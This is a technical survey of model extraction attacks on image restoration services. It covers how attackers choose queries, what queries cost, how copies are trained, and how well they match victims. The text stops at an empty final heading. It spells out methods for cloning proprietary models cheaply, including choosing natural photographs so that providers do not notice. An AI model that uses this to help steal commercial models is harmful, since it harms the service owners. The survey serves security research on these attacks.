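# Query selection in model extraction attacks on image restoration models

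## Image restoration models and what it means to copy one

Image restoration is the task of recovering a clean image from a damaged one. The damage may be noise from low light, blur from camera shake, rain, or low resolution. Most research on the problem now uses neural networks, and several companies sell restoration by the image. A customer uploads an image and downloads a restored version, while the network stays on the company's servers.

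A customer who keeps the degraded and restored versions of enough pictures can use the pairs to train a second network that does the same job. Security researchers call this a model extraction attack. The network under attack is the victim model, the imitation is the copy, and each picture the attacker sends to the victim is a query. Query selection is the choice of those pictures, and the open question is how much that choice affects the copy.

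Most research on extraction concerns classifiers, which return a label such as "cat" or "dog". If a small change to a picture flips the label, the picture lies near the boundary between two classes. Such pictures reveal the most about where the boundary runs, so an attacker can use them to choose queries. A restoration model returns another picture, so there is no such boundary to look for. *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that nobody knows which output images carry more information about the victim model.

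### The damage and its repair

Most of the field starts from one equation:

y = A(x) + n

Here x is the clean image, A is the degradation, n is random noise and y is the damaged image that the model receives. Tachella and Davies (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, call denoising the simplest case, because A leaves the image unchanged and only the noise needs removing. In deblurring, A replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights form the blur kernel, whose shape depends on how the camera moved or how far it was out of focus. In super-resolution, A blurs the image and then discards most of its pixels. If the small image has a quarter of the original width and height, one pixel remains for every sixteen. Rain fits the equation a little less neatly, because Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Driven Ultra-High-Definition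 Image Restoration*, write a rainy image as the clean one plus a layer of streaks, so A adds the streaks.

Running the equation backwards is hard because y does not determine x. For example, infinitely many large pictures shrink to the same small one. A restoration model learns how pictures usually look from a training set of clean images and their damaged counterparts, and uses this to choose among the possible originals.

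The image a model returns depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The simplest choice is the squared difference between the model's output and the clean image, pixel by pixel. Tachella and Davies show that with this loss and enough data, the output of a flexible enough network approaches the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by probability. If an edge could lie in either of two places, the average has a soft edge spread across both, so models trained only for pixel accuracy tend to return slightly blurry pictures.

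Developers who want crisper results add other terms to the loss. A perceptual loss compares the features, such as textures and shapes, that another trained network extracts from the two images, so it penalizes slightly misplaced detail less. An adversarial loss uses a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish restored images from real ones while the restoration model is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Together, the two networks form a generative adversarial network (GAN). Models trained with these extra terms usually produce images that look better to people, despite scoring worse on pixel-by-pixel comparisons.

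Restoration papers use the terms "non-blind" and "blind" in two senses. In the wider literature, the terms describe what information the algorithm has. *Framelet-Based Blind Image Restoration with Minimax Concave Regularization* (2026), for example, counts deblurring as non-blind when the algorithm has the exact blur kernel, and as blind when it has no prior information about the kernel. Spingarn and Michaeli (2024), in *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example*, instead call a problem non-blind when every image has the same degradation, and blind when the degradation varies from image to image. The second sense is the one that matters for copying, because one input and its output can only show how the victim handles one degradation.

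The supplement to the WACV 2026 conference version of *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example* gives the noise and blur settings. The noise has a standard deviation of 25 in non-blind denoising and one that varies randomly between 5 and 55 in blind denoising. For defocus blur, the kernel width is either fixed at 5 or drawn from the range 3 to 13.

Restoring real photographs is mostly a blind problem. *Proxies for Distortion and Consistency with Applications for Real-World Image Restoration* (2025) treats the degradation in a real-world picture as typically unknown, one of many that could have produced the image. Some recent models also handle several kinds of damage at once. The model in *ImIR* (2026) covers darkening, rain, haze, blur, sensor noise and JPEG compression, and it can infer the necessary repair from the picture alone. A commercial service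 presumably has to handle similarly varied and unknown damage, because its customers upload whatever pictures they have.

### Patches and receptive fields

Many restoration models are convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, say three pixels by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Because the weights stay the same, the network treats a patch (a small square block of pixels) the same way in the top left corner as in the middle. This property, called shift-equivariance, explains why one picture can hold a great deal of training material.

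After one such layer, each output pixel depends on a 3×3 patch of the input. A second layer widens this to 5×5, because each of the nine values it combines depends on its own 3×3 patch. Every further layer adds two pixels to the width, so fifteen layers reach 31×31. This area is the network's receptive field, and input pixels outside it cannot affect the output pixel.

Spingarn and Michaeli point out that if a network is shift-equivariant and has a receptive field of k×k pixels, every k×k patch in a picture is in effect a separate training example for the copy, labelled with the victim's output at the patch's centre. They also note that real networks seldom fit this description exactly. Steps that shrink and re-enlarge the image disturb the equivariance. Attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence one another, and some ways of normalising values inside the network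 stretch the formal receptive field to the whole picture. The effective receptive field, the area of the input that noticeably influences one output pixel, is therefore a more useful measure, and in several denoisers it is small.

### How an attacker makes a copy

The procedure is short. The attacker chooses some input images, sends them to the victim V and stores what comes back. Then the attacker trains a copy C so that its outputs on those same images come as close as possible to the stored ones. In symbols, training looks for the C that minimises

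average over queries y of d(C(y), V(y))

where d is some measure of distance between two images. Mi and colleagues leave d general. Spingarn and Michaeli use the squared pixel difference, having tried other losses without finding a better one.

That expression contains no clean images. The original developer needed pairs of damaged and clean images, which can be expensive or impossible to collect, but the attacker needs only damaged images and the victim's outputs. The objective also covers only the queries, so query selection matters because C's behavior on other images depends on what the queries had in common with them.

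Papers on the subject make broadly similar assumptions about the attacker. *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* (Szyller, Duddu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who knows what the service is for and can choose a suitable network design for the copy, but does not know the victim's exact architecture, weights or training data. The attacker wants to stop paying for the service or to undercut it with a rival one. The attacker cannot see how a small change in the victim's weights would affect its output, and receives only an ordinary image file, which has each colour value rounded to one of 256 levels (8 bits) and may also be compressed. The rounding does little harm because it changes each value by at most half a level.

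The experiments do not always match this description. Spingarn and Michaeli also consider a weaker attacker who sends no queries and instead takes an input and its output from a company's website or an academic article. This attacker can choose only among the pairs the owner has published, and there may be just one. Their main restoration experiments, however, favor the attacker by giving the copy the same architecture as the victim, which an outsider would have to guess. They tested mismatched architectures separately and report that the mismatch typically made only a marginal difference.

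### Two ways to judge the result

A copy can be good in two senses. Fidelity is how closely its outputs match the victim's outputs on new images. Task performance is how close its outputs come to the true clean images, whatever the victim would have returned. Mi and colleagues write both as average distances. For a restoration task with known clean images, their definitions amount to

fidelity: average over test images of d(C(y), V(y))

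task performance: average over test images of d(C(y), x)

With a distance, lower is better. The usual yardstick runs the other way. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, turns the pixel error into decibels, and higher means closer. For images with values from 0 to 255 the formula is

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

where RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared pixel difference. Take an RMSE of 5. Then 255 / 5 = 51, the base-10 logarithm of 51 is about 1.7076, and twenty times that is 34.15 dB. Spingarn and Michaeli count a copy as successful above this value. For an RMSE of 3 the ratio is 85, its logarithm is about 1.929, and the result is about 38.6 dB. The scale is logarithmic, so halving the error always adds about 6 dB, wherever one starts.

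Mi and colleagues remark that fidelity and task performance "can vary independently", which is true up to a point. Suppose a victim returns every picture 10 levels too bright. A copy that reproduces this error exactly has perfect fidelity but a task performance of 28.1 dB, while a copy that returns the clean image has perfect task performance but a fidelity of 28.1 dB. A third copy, 10 levels too dark, has the same task performance as the first but a fidelity of only 22.1 dB.

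A copy's closeness to the victim and its closeness to the truth are not fully independent, however. On any one image, the copy's RMSE from the truth cannot exceed its RMSE from the victim plus the victim's RMSE from the truth, so a copy that closely matches an accurate victim is also accurate. One measure can be good while the other is poor when the victim is mediocre or the copy matches it only loosely.

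Spingarn and Michaeli report a case of the first kind. They trained two networks to take images of cells under one stain and predict how the same cells would look under a nuclear stain. One network was trained with only a squared-error loss, while the other also used perceptual and adversarial losses. They then copied each network from a single 512×512 example.

| Victim's training loss (Spingarn and Michaeli) | Copy against victim | Victim against truth | Copy against truth |
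|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 34.56 dB | 26.15 dB | 24.58 dB |
| Squared error, perceptual and adversarial | 28.56 dB | 25.13 dB | 23.86 dB |

The first copy passes the 34.15 dB mark for fidelity but is still far from the true images, because its victim was too. The second has twice the pixel error against its victim and fails on fidelity, yet measured against the true images it is only 0.72 dB worse than the first. This example covers only two victims and one task, stain prediction, which is related to restoration, so it shows that fidelity and task performance can differ widely, but not how common this is.

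The gap can also vanish. When Mi and colleagues copied a super-resolution model, their copy scored 29.73 dB against both the victim and the truth, while the victim scored 34.56 dB against the truth. The copy's own errors were so large that the choice of reference hardly mattered. For commercial services, they could measure only fidelity because they did not have the providers' training data.

The papers also differ in their aims, so a success in one might not count as a success in the other. Szyller and colleagues want a copy whose results are comparable to the victim's and say explicitly that they do not seek an exact replica, while Spingarn and Michaeli want precise replication.

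This literature also uses three other measures. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small windows in two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS approximates human perception by comparing two images through the internal features of a trained network, and lower values mean the images are more similar. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of such features across two sets of images, and lower values again mean greater similarity. Because FID doesn't compare individual pairs of outputs, a copy could have a good score and still return the wrong result for a particular image.

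### What a query costs

Most services charge for queries, so an attacker has to choose which images to send. The number of queries an attacker can send or afford is the query budget. Mi and colleagues listed prices in their 2024 paper. For image translation, their term for services that turn one image into another, including restoration, Baidu AI Cloud charged $0.0064 to $0.0614 per image, VanceAI $0.035 and Imglarger $0.09. Classification was far cheaper, at $0.0008 to $0.001 per image from Amazon, $0.001 to $0.0015 from Google Cloud and $0.00029 to $0.00041 from Baidu. At Baidu, the only company in both lists, translating an image cost at least fifteen times as much as classifying one.

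The total cost is still too low to deter anyone who hopes to launch a rival service. Mi and colleagues used 2,000 images to attack each of several commercial cartoon filters, and at their listed prices 2,000 queries cost $180 at Imglarger and between about $13 and $123 at Baidu. Mi and colleagues also note that some vendors sell a locked copy of the model to run on the buyer's own machine. Each extra query is then free.

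Money is therefore probably a lesser constraint than detection. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that providers can watch for suspicious patterns of use. A customer who sends thousands of unrelated pictures is easier to notice than one who sends a handful. Image size also matters because the listed prices are per image. A 512×512 picture contains sixteen times as many pixels as a 128×128 one, so where the service charges the same for both, an attacker can get much more of the victim's output from the same number of queries.

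## Choosing queries by how informative they are

If every query costs money or attracts attention, an attacker would want to send only the pictures that most improve the copy. Research on classifiers started from this idea, for good reason. Suppose a classifier labels every number between 0 and 1 as "low" or "high", and an attacker wants to locate the threshold to within a thousandth. An attacker who starts in the middle and halves the remaining interval each time needs ten queries. One who picks numbers at random needs about two thousand, because most of them land far from the threshold, where the attacker could have predicted the label.

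Active learning means choosing which examples to have labelled. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier theoretical work on how this can reduce the number of labels needed for simple models such as decision trees. Classifiers return little information per query, at most 3.3 bits for a label with ten classes, so an attacker has good reason to choose each query carefully.

### Reinforcement learning in Knockoff Nets

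Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, used reinforcement learning to choose the queries. Their attacker starts with a large pool of pictures in labelled categories, such as the 1.2 million photographs and 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a public collection. The categories need not match the victim's classes. Each category z has a potential H(z), which sets the probability of drawing it:

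π(z) = e^H(z) / (sum of e^H(z′) over all categories z′)

At each step the attacker draws a category, sends pictures from it to the victim and computes a reward r from the answers. The potential of that category then changes:

new H(z) = old H(z) + α · (r − r̄) · (1 − π(z))

Here r̄ is the recent average reward and α is the step size. A category that earns more than the recent average becomes more likely to be chosen, and the others become less likely because the probabilities must sum to one. In the full method, the categories form a tree, and the attacker chooses this way at each level, from broad groups to narrow ones.

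Orekondy and colleagues tried several rewards. One favours images on which the victim is confident, measured by the gap between its two highest class probabilities. Another favours classes that the victim has rarely returned lately, and a third favours images on which the copy's prediction differs most from the victim's.

In the threshold example, the useful queries lie close to the boundary, but rewarding confidence can help here because most of the pool is irrelevant to the victim. A bird classifier may well be uncertain about a photograph of a truck, but that query does little to help the copy classify birds. When Orekondy and colleagues rewarded uncertainty instead, the copies did worse.

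They attacked four classifiers with 60,000 queries each. The table gives the copy's accuracy (%) with random queries, then with the learned policy.

| Image pool (Orekondy and colleagues) | Everyday objects | Bird species | Indoor scenes | Diabetic eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool that includes the victims' training images | 76.6 → 82.7 | 68.3 → 74.7 | 68.3 → 76.3 | 48.9 → 48.3 |
| ImageNet | 75.4 → 76.2 | 68.0 → 69.7 | 66.5 → 69.9 | 47.7 → 44.6 |
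| OpenImages | 73.6 → 74.2 | 65.6 → 70.1 | 69.9 → 70.2 | 47.0 → 47.7 |

The average gain is 5.0 points in the mixed pool but 1.1 points in the other two. Orekondy and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all four victims, but the copy of the eye-disease victim got worse in two of the three pools. They attribute the weak result for that victim in the mixed pool to its confidence on every picture, which left the policy with little to learn from.

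The most striking reduction in queries also came from the mixed pool, where the policy needed only 10,000 queries to match the bird accuracy of 60,000 random ones. But the policy came to prefer mostly the victim's own classes, so it had largely found the victim's domain inside a much bigger collection. That is useful, but it is a different task from finding the most informative images within that domain. An outsider would also rarely have the victim's training images in the pool. When Orekondy and colleagues attacked a commercial face-analysis service, they used random queries because they had no suitable category labels. About $30 of queries gave them copies with 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy.

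### Uncertainty and coverage in ActiveThief

Pal and colleagues did not use category labels. Their attacker sends the victim a random first batch, trains a copy on the outputs and runs the copy on all the unsent pictures. Ranking the pictures this way requires no queries to the victim. The attacker uses the copy's predictions to choose the next batch, and retrains the copy from scratch after every round.

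Uncertainty selection ranks pictures by the entropy of the copy's predicted class probabilities:

entropy = −(sum of p · log₂ p over the classes)

With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99–1 prediction has about 0.08 bits. The attacker sends the pictures with the highest entropy, which are usually those near the copy's decision boundary. One weakness is that many of these pictures may be nearly alike.

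K-center selection aims for coverage instead. For each unsent picture, the attacker measures how far its predicted probabilities are from those of the nearest picture already chosen. The attacker adds the picture with the largest distance to the batch and repeats this until the batch is full.

Pal and colleagues tested both rules on three image classifiers, for handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), with five budgets between 10,000 and 30,000 queries. They measured agreement, the share of test images that copy and victim put in the same class, which is the classifier equivalent of fidelity. Across the fifteen combinations of classifier and budget, uncertainty selection beat random choice by an average of 0.4 percentage points but did worse in six. K-center beat random choice by an average of 1.8 points and did worse in one. It did best on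 traffic signs, where 20,000 k-center queries gave nearly the same agreement (83.6%) as 30,000 random ones (83.8%).

Chance may account for some of these differences. Pal and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no error bars. On one of their text classifiers, agreement under random selection fell from 78.8% to 74.7% when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries. Extra data should not lower agreement that much, so chance can apparently change a single result by more than k-center's average gain.

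The kind of image mattered much more than the method of selecting images. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 images of random noise gave 10.6% agreement, about the same as guessing, while 10,000 random photographs gave 63.8%. Choosing the photographs with k-center instead of at random added about one point on average.

### Later tests of the same idea

Both methods are now mainly baselines. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) tested defences against Knockoff Nets without the adaptive policy and described that simpler version as state of the art. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the adaptive policy, however, with a reward based on the copy's loss.

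*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the repeated rounds with one calculation before the first query. A language model compares the names of ImageNet's categories with the names of the victim's classes, and the attacker draws more pictures from the categories with similar names. The paper's main comparison is with methods that train a generator to produce synthetic queries. Against a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.0% accuracy, 100,000 public photographs produced a copy with 94.4% accuracy. One generator-based method produced a copy with 40.6% accuracy using 20 million queries, and another reached 65.2% using 250,000 queries. Marich, an active-learning method that also draws on public data, reached 90.7% using 100,000 queries.

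Zhu and colleagues found that the language guidance added 0.37 points over random ImageNet pictures, while the method's accuracy varied by about 0.26 points between runs. Most of the lead over Marich therefore probably came from the way they trained the copy. On these figures, their training method would have beaten Marich even with random pictures.

Medical images are a harder test because few are public and an attacker can't send 100,000 of them. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) allowed 5,000 queries and returned only the top label. On their first victim, which detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images, k-center raised the copy's accuracy from 66.4% to 71.3% but lowered its agreement with the victim from 71.3% to 68.9%. These percentages fit a test set of 122 images, so the gain would be six images and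 the loss three. On a COVID-19 classifier, k-center was slightly worse than random on both measures, by 0.4 points in accuracy and 2.1 in agreement.

Raj and colleagues also attacked six classifiers of ordinary images with 5,000 queries each. The table gives the agreement in per cent.

| Selection (Raj and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects | Bird species | Indoor scenes |
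|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.6 | 67.8 | 66.7 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 36.2 |
| Uncertainty | 80.6 | 41.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 | 15.1 | 39.3 |
| K-center | 72.0 | 73.3 | 68.7 | 45.2 | 20.1 | 42.9 |

K-center selection beats random selection in five of six cases but does much worse on digits. Uncertainty selection scores far below random selection on house numbers and CIFAR-10, probably because a copy trained on few answers approximates the victim's decision boundary poorly, which makes its uncertainty a bad guide to choosing queries. On digits, the accuracy and agreement reported for uncertainty selection both match those for random selection to two decimals, which may be a copying error.

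Raj and colleagues gained more by using the images they had not sent to the victim model. They trained a second copy on the victim's outputs and on the first copy's confident predictions for the unsent images. On the gallbladder task, this raised agreement from 71.3% to 74.6% with random queries and from 68.9% to 80.3% with k-center. Like Zhu and colleagues, they improved the copy by changing the training, without sending more queries.

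Comparing these results across papers is risky. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks are comparable. The papers differ in what data the attacker has, what the victim returns and whether the copy shares the victim's architecture, and few state their assumptions explicitly. The results above are hard to compare for the same reason: Orekondy and colleagues gave the attacker full probabilities and measured accuracy, while Pal and colleagues mostly returned only the top label and measured agreement. Comparisons within a single paper are safer. In those, k-center selection usually helps by a few points, while uncertainty selection is unreliable.

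### Choosing queries without a decision boundary

These gains are modest even for classifiers. Entropy and confidence are both calculated from class probabilities, which a restoration model does not return, so much of the information that produced the gains is unavailable. This is why Mi and colleagues object that nobody knows which outputs are the most informative.

The threshold example does not apply to restoration either. In many restoration models, a small change to the input changes the output only slightly, so there is no sharp boundary for the attacker to find by halving an interval. Most queries are also useful, because every output pixel gives the attacker a value to train the copy on, whereas a query to a classifier is wasted when it returns an obvious label. A 512×512 colour image with 8 bits per channel occupies about 6.3 million bits, though it provides far less new information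 because most of those bits are predictable from the input.

Mi and colleagues focused instead on the mismatch between the attacker's images and the victim's domain. Their objection is convincing against uncertainty selection, but it does not rule out every method above. K-center can still be used for restoration because it needs only a measure of distance between images, and so can the third reward in Knockoff Nets, which needs only a comparison of two outputs.

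The closest substitute for uncertainty is disagreement. An attacker could train several copies on the same answers, each from different random starting weights, and run them all on an unsent picture. If they return different images, the existing queries have not settled what the victim would do with it. For squared error, an exact identity supports this. With M copies C₁ to C_M whose average output is C̄, and a victim V, every picture satisfies

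average of (C_m − V)² = (C̄ − V)² + average of (C_m − C̄)²

The left side is the copies' average error. The last term is their disagreement, which the attacker can compute without a query. Since the remaining term cannot be negative, the average error is at least as large as the disagreement.

Disagreement between copies gives only a lower bound on their average squared error. If two copies return pixel values of 100 and 110, their disagreement is 25. Their average squared error is also 25 if the victim would have returned 105, but it is 250 if the victim would have returned 120, and the disagreement is still 25. Copies with the same architecture and training data may well share mistakes, and disagreement cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

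This method has one advantage in extraction. In ordinary restoration, lost detail makes some pictures impossible to predict accurately, and an active learner can waste effort on them. The attacker wants to predict the victim's output, which for many restoration models is a fixed function of the input, so disagreement comes from the copies and their training, not from randomness in that output. The attacker would lose this advantage if the victim added random detail.

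The copy's own error is a more direct signal, but the attacker can measure it only after querying the victim. Comparing the two outputs then shows where the copy went wrong, so the attacker could look for more pictures with similar content. In attacks on classifiers, however, Orekondy and colleagues found that adding the loss and diversity rewards made the copies slightly worse in the mixed pool, and that all three rewards together helped little or not at all in the other pools. A large error may also mean that the copy's network is too small for the task, in which case more pictures of the same kind won't help much.

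An attacker can select for coverage without using the victim or a trained copy. The attacker could apply the k-center rule to patches, preferring pictures whose patches are least like those already sent. K-center was the more dependable rule for classifiers, which is a reason to try this first. But Pal and colleagues measured distance between class probabilities, which filter out differences that don't affect the classifier's output, while distance between raw patches includes every difference. Two patches of the same grass may differ at almost every pixel yet be equally useful for training the copy in the same way, and always choosing the most distant patch will tend to select oddities. Entropy and similarity scores can estimate how varied a picture's patches are with less computation.

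Disagreement and coverage are old ideas in active learning for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Developers of super-resolution models, who already have the clean images, sometimes train more heavily on the patches their model restores worst. But no published study appears to have tested any of these methods for extracting a restoration model. The wider literature on model extraction is little help. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models and describe the work outside image classification as scattered.

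Choosing photographs by how informative they are may bring only small gains. A 512×512 photograph contains more than 230,000 overlapping 31×31 patches, and the attacker has to take the easy ones along with the hard ones. A few random photographs may therefore already contain most of what a careful search would find. Selection helps more in blind restoration, where an attacker who adds the noise can spread the queries across the whole range of noise levels without estimating which pictures are informative.

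## Using many images from the victim's domain

An attacker who cannot tell in advance which images are informative can send many images from the victim's domain. For example, to copy a model that enlarges photographs, the attacker would collect a few thousand photographs of any subject. Szyller and colleagues tested this approach in 2021, in what they describe as the first extraction attack on image translation models. Mi and colleagues revised it in 2024. They doubt that an attacker can tell from a victim's outputs which queries are worth sending, and they expect the attacker's images to differ from the victim's training images. They therefore kept the queries the same and changed how the copy learns from them.

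The two papers attack nine models in total. Only two are restoration models, both for super-resolution, so there is little direct evidence.

### Thousands of ordinary pictures

Szyller and colleagues describe an attacker who picks a public image collection of the same general kind as the victim's training data and does not look for especially useful images. They argue that synthetic or specially chosen queries would form a pattern that a provider could detect, while ordinary photographs look like any other customer's.

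The attacker also gets matched pairs of input and output images, which the developer may have lacked. For example, the developer of a model that turns photographs into Monet-style paintings has no Monet painting that matches each photograph, but the victim model returns a painted version of every photograph the attacker sends. This advantage mostly disappears in super-resolution, because a developer can make pairs by shrinking large photographs.

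| Task (Szyller and colleagues) | Victim's training inputs | Attacker's queries | Queries per training input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to Monet painting | 6,287 | 14,034 | 2.2 |
| Selfie to anime face | 3,400 | 162,770 | 48 |
| Super-resolution | 800 | 2,650 | 3.3 |

In every case the attacker used more input images than the developer had.

The super-resolution victim was SRGAN, a generative adversarial network that enlarges an image fourfold in each direction. Szyller and colleagues trained it on photographs from DIV2K, a public collection of high-resolution pictures. For the attack, they shrank photographs from a similar collection, Flickr2K, using bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby original pixels. They sent the small versions to the victim and trained the copy, a related network called SRResNet, on the victim's outputs. They tested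 both networks on 200 other DIV2K photographs and 294 pictures from standard test sets. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Comparison (Szyller and colleagues) | DIV2K, PSNR (dB) | DIV2K, SSIM | Standard sets, PSNR (dB) | Standard sets, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim against truth | 24.67 ± 1.81 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 22.59 ± 4.51 | 0.69 ± 0.12 |
| Copy against victim | 24.74 ± 5.04 | 0.75 ± 0.08 | 20.64 ± 3.33 | 0.76 ± 0.09 |
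| Copy against truth | 23.24 ± 3.77 | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 18.13 ± 3.61 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |

Szyller and colleagues conclude that the copy performs similarly to the victim. On DIV2K, that is a fair description of task performance. The copy is 1.43 dB worse in PSNR and slightly better in SSIM, but the spreads are wide enough that neither difference means much. On the standard sets, the copy is 4.46 dB worse, which corresponds to a pixel error about two-thirds larger. From DIV2K to the standard sets, the victim's PSNR drops by about 2 dB and the copy's by about 5 dB. The copy may therefore generalize less well than the victim to images from other sources, though the spreads of 3 to 5 dB make this weak evidence.

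Fidelity is poor on both test sets. A PSNR of 24.74 dB corresponds to an error of about 15 brightness levels out of 255, and 20.64 dB to about 24 levels. Neither would count as a successful copy under Spingarn and Michaeli's threshold of 5 levels. Szyller and colleagues wanted comparable results rather than a replica, so low fidelity isn't a failure by their standard. But their results don't show how closely a copy could match a restoration model if the attacker had thousands of suitable photographs and trained the copy better.

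The style-transfer copies did reasonably well. On the larger test sets, the Monet copy's outputs had an FID of 54.0 from real Monet paintings, compared with 49.6 for the victim's. The anime copy's outputs had an FID of 69.4 from real anime faces, compared with 56.1 for its victim's. Szyller and colleagues also asked 125 people to rate 20 transformed pictures per task from 1 to 5, half from the victim and half from the copy. The anime models scored almost the same, 3.11 for the victim and 3.08 for the copy. The Monet copy scored 2.91 and its victim 3.20, a statistically significant gap but within the margin they treated as equivalent. Participants judged whether the styling had worked, so the study measures task performance and not whether the copy returns the same pictures as the victim.

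### Cutting the number of queries

Szyller and colleagues then repeated the attacks with random subsets of 75%, 50% and 25% of the queries. The Monet copy stopped improving beyond 75%, or about 10,500 pictures, and the anime copy beyond 50%, or about 81,000. They attribute the anime copy's plateau to redundancy, because the celebrity photographs used in that attack are numerous and very similar. With a quarter of those photographs, the anime copy's FID on the larger test set rose from 69.4 to 91.4.

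The super-resolution copy kept improving as photographs were added, up to the full 2,650. Using only three-quarters of them lowered its SSIM against the true images from 0.80 to 0.61 on DIV2K and from 0.61 to 0.48 on the standard sets.

That is a steep drop for losing a quarter of the pictures. One possible cause is shorter training. If each copy made the same number of passes over its data, a smaller set also meant fewer weight updates, so training may have ended too early. A shortage of image content seems unlikely to be the cause, because the remaining 2,000 or so photographs come from the same collection and still contain an enormous number of patches, and Spingarn and Michaeli report copying many image-to-image models from one example.

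A second experiment supports the same conclusion. An attacker can mirror a query and its stored output left to right, and use the mirrored pair as an extra training example without contacting the victim. The pair is valid as long as the victim treats a picture and its mirror image alike. With three-quarters of the photographs, mirroring raised SSIM from 0.61 to 0.65 on DIV2K and from 0.48 to 0.52 on the standard sets, which recovered between a fifth and a third of the SSIM lost by leaving out the other photographs. With the full set, mirroring no longer improved the average. Rotating the pictures by five degrees or raising their contrast made almost no difference to super-resolution at any size.

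### Domain shift

Szyller and colleagues could match the victim's domain because they knew what it was, but an outside attacker usually has to guess. Domain shift is the difference between the victim's training images and the images the attacker sends. Mi and colleagues call it a fundamental factor in how well extraction works.

Training compares the copy with the victim only on the queries, so a mismatch between the queries and other pictures can hide how badly the copy does on those pictures. Suppose a copy has an error of 2 levels on smooth areas and 10 levels on fine texture. On queries that are 90% smooth, its mean squared error is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100 = 13.6, which gives a PSNR of 36.8 dB. On test pictures that are half texture, these become 52 and 31.0 dB. An attacker who checked the copy only on pictures like the queries would overestimate its PSNR on the test pictures by almost 6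 dB.

Mi and colleagues illustrate a further mechanism with a model that turns horses into zebras. Its developers trained it mainly on photographs of horses in the wild. The attacker's collection also includes statues and paintings of horses, and the victim model fails to put proper stripes on some of them. These failed outputs then enter the copy's training set, and Mi and colleagues describe them as noise.

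Whether these examples are noise depends on the attacker's goal. A statue without stripes is a bad example for an attacker who wants a working zebra filter, but a correct one for an attacker who wants fidelity, because the victim returns it. Any harm to fidelity would have to be indirect, for instance if the copy's network used up capacity on statues that it will never be given again. The argument that such examples are noise also seems weaker for restoration. A super-resolution model trained on photographs still returns a larger picture when given a cartoon. The texture may be wrong, but the output is rarely as complete a failure as a zebra without stripes.

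### Two changes to training

Mi and colleagues' first change is to add a term called wavelet regularization to the loss. A discrete wavelet transform splits an image into one low-frequency band, which is a smaller, smoother version of the image, and three high-frequency bands, which record the detail that smoothing removes. The three correspond to horizontal, vertical and diagonal changes in brightness.

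The simplest wavelet transform works on blocks of two by two pixels. If a block has the value 100 in its left column and 110 in its right column, its average is 105, and the step of 10 from left to right goes into one of the high-frequency bands. A blurry copy that returns 105 for all four pixels has the right average, so the low-frequency band matches and the whole error lies in the high-frequency bands.

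Mi and colleagues compare those bands directly:

L_w = average over queries y of ‖H(C(y)) − H(V(y))‖₁

H takes the high-frequency bands of an image, and the double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The total loss is

L = L₀ + α · L_w

where L₀ is the ordinary loss of the network they chose for the copy, and α sets the weight of the new term. They raise α gradually, to 0.15 for style transfer and 0.25 for super-resolution, so that the new term does not disturb the others early on. Their reason for the term is earlier research which found that generative adversarial networks reproduce low frequencies well and high frequencies badly.

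Mi and colleagues also claim that the term makes the copy simpler and stops it from fitting noise. The formula doesn't obviously do either, because it penalizes any difference from the victim's fine detail, including detail the victim got wrong. A more modest reading is that the term gives edges and textures more weight than an ordinary pixel loss does. That should help fidelity whether or not the queries match the victim's domain.

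The second change concerns how training adjusts the copy's weights, w. Ordinary training looks for weights where the loss L(w) is low. Sharpness-aware minimization, a method from 2020, also asks how fast the loss rises nearby:

sharpness = (largest L(w + ε) for any change ε of length at most ρ) − L(w)

It then minimizes the sum of the sharpness and the loss. The two L(w) terms cancel, so the method in effect minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding the exact worst case would take too long, so each step approximates it with the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

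ε = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

new w = w − η · ∇L(w + ε)

The first line moves the weights a distance ρ uphill. The second calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights, with step size η. Each step therefore needs two gradient calculations instead of one. Mi and colleagues apply the procedure separately to each network used to train the copy, with ρ at 0.05 for style transfer and 0.03 for super-resolution.

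The purpose is to end training in a wide valley of the loss instead of a narrow one. Suppose the loss near its minimum is k times the squared distance from it, and a change of images moves the minimum by 0.1. The loss at the old position then rises by 1 in a narrow valley with k = 100, but by only 0.01 in a wide valley with k = 1. The loss of a copy in the wide valley should therefore rise less when the images change. This is plausible, but a change of images can also reshape the valley, so a flat minimum does not guarantee tolerance to new images. Mi and colleagues show that the method flattened the loss around the copy's weights in the horse-to-zebra task.

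### A photo-trained victim and anime queries

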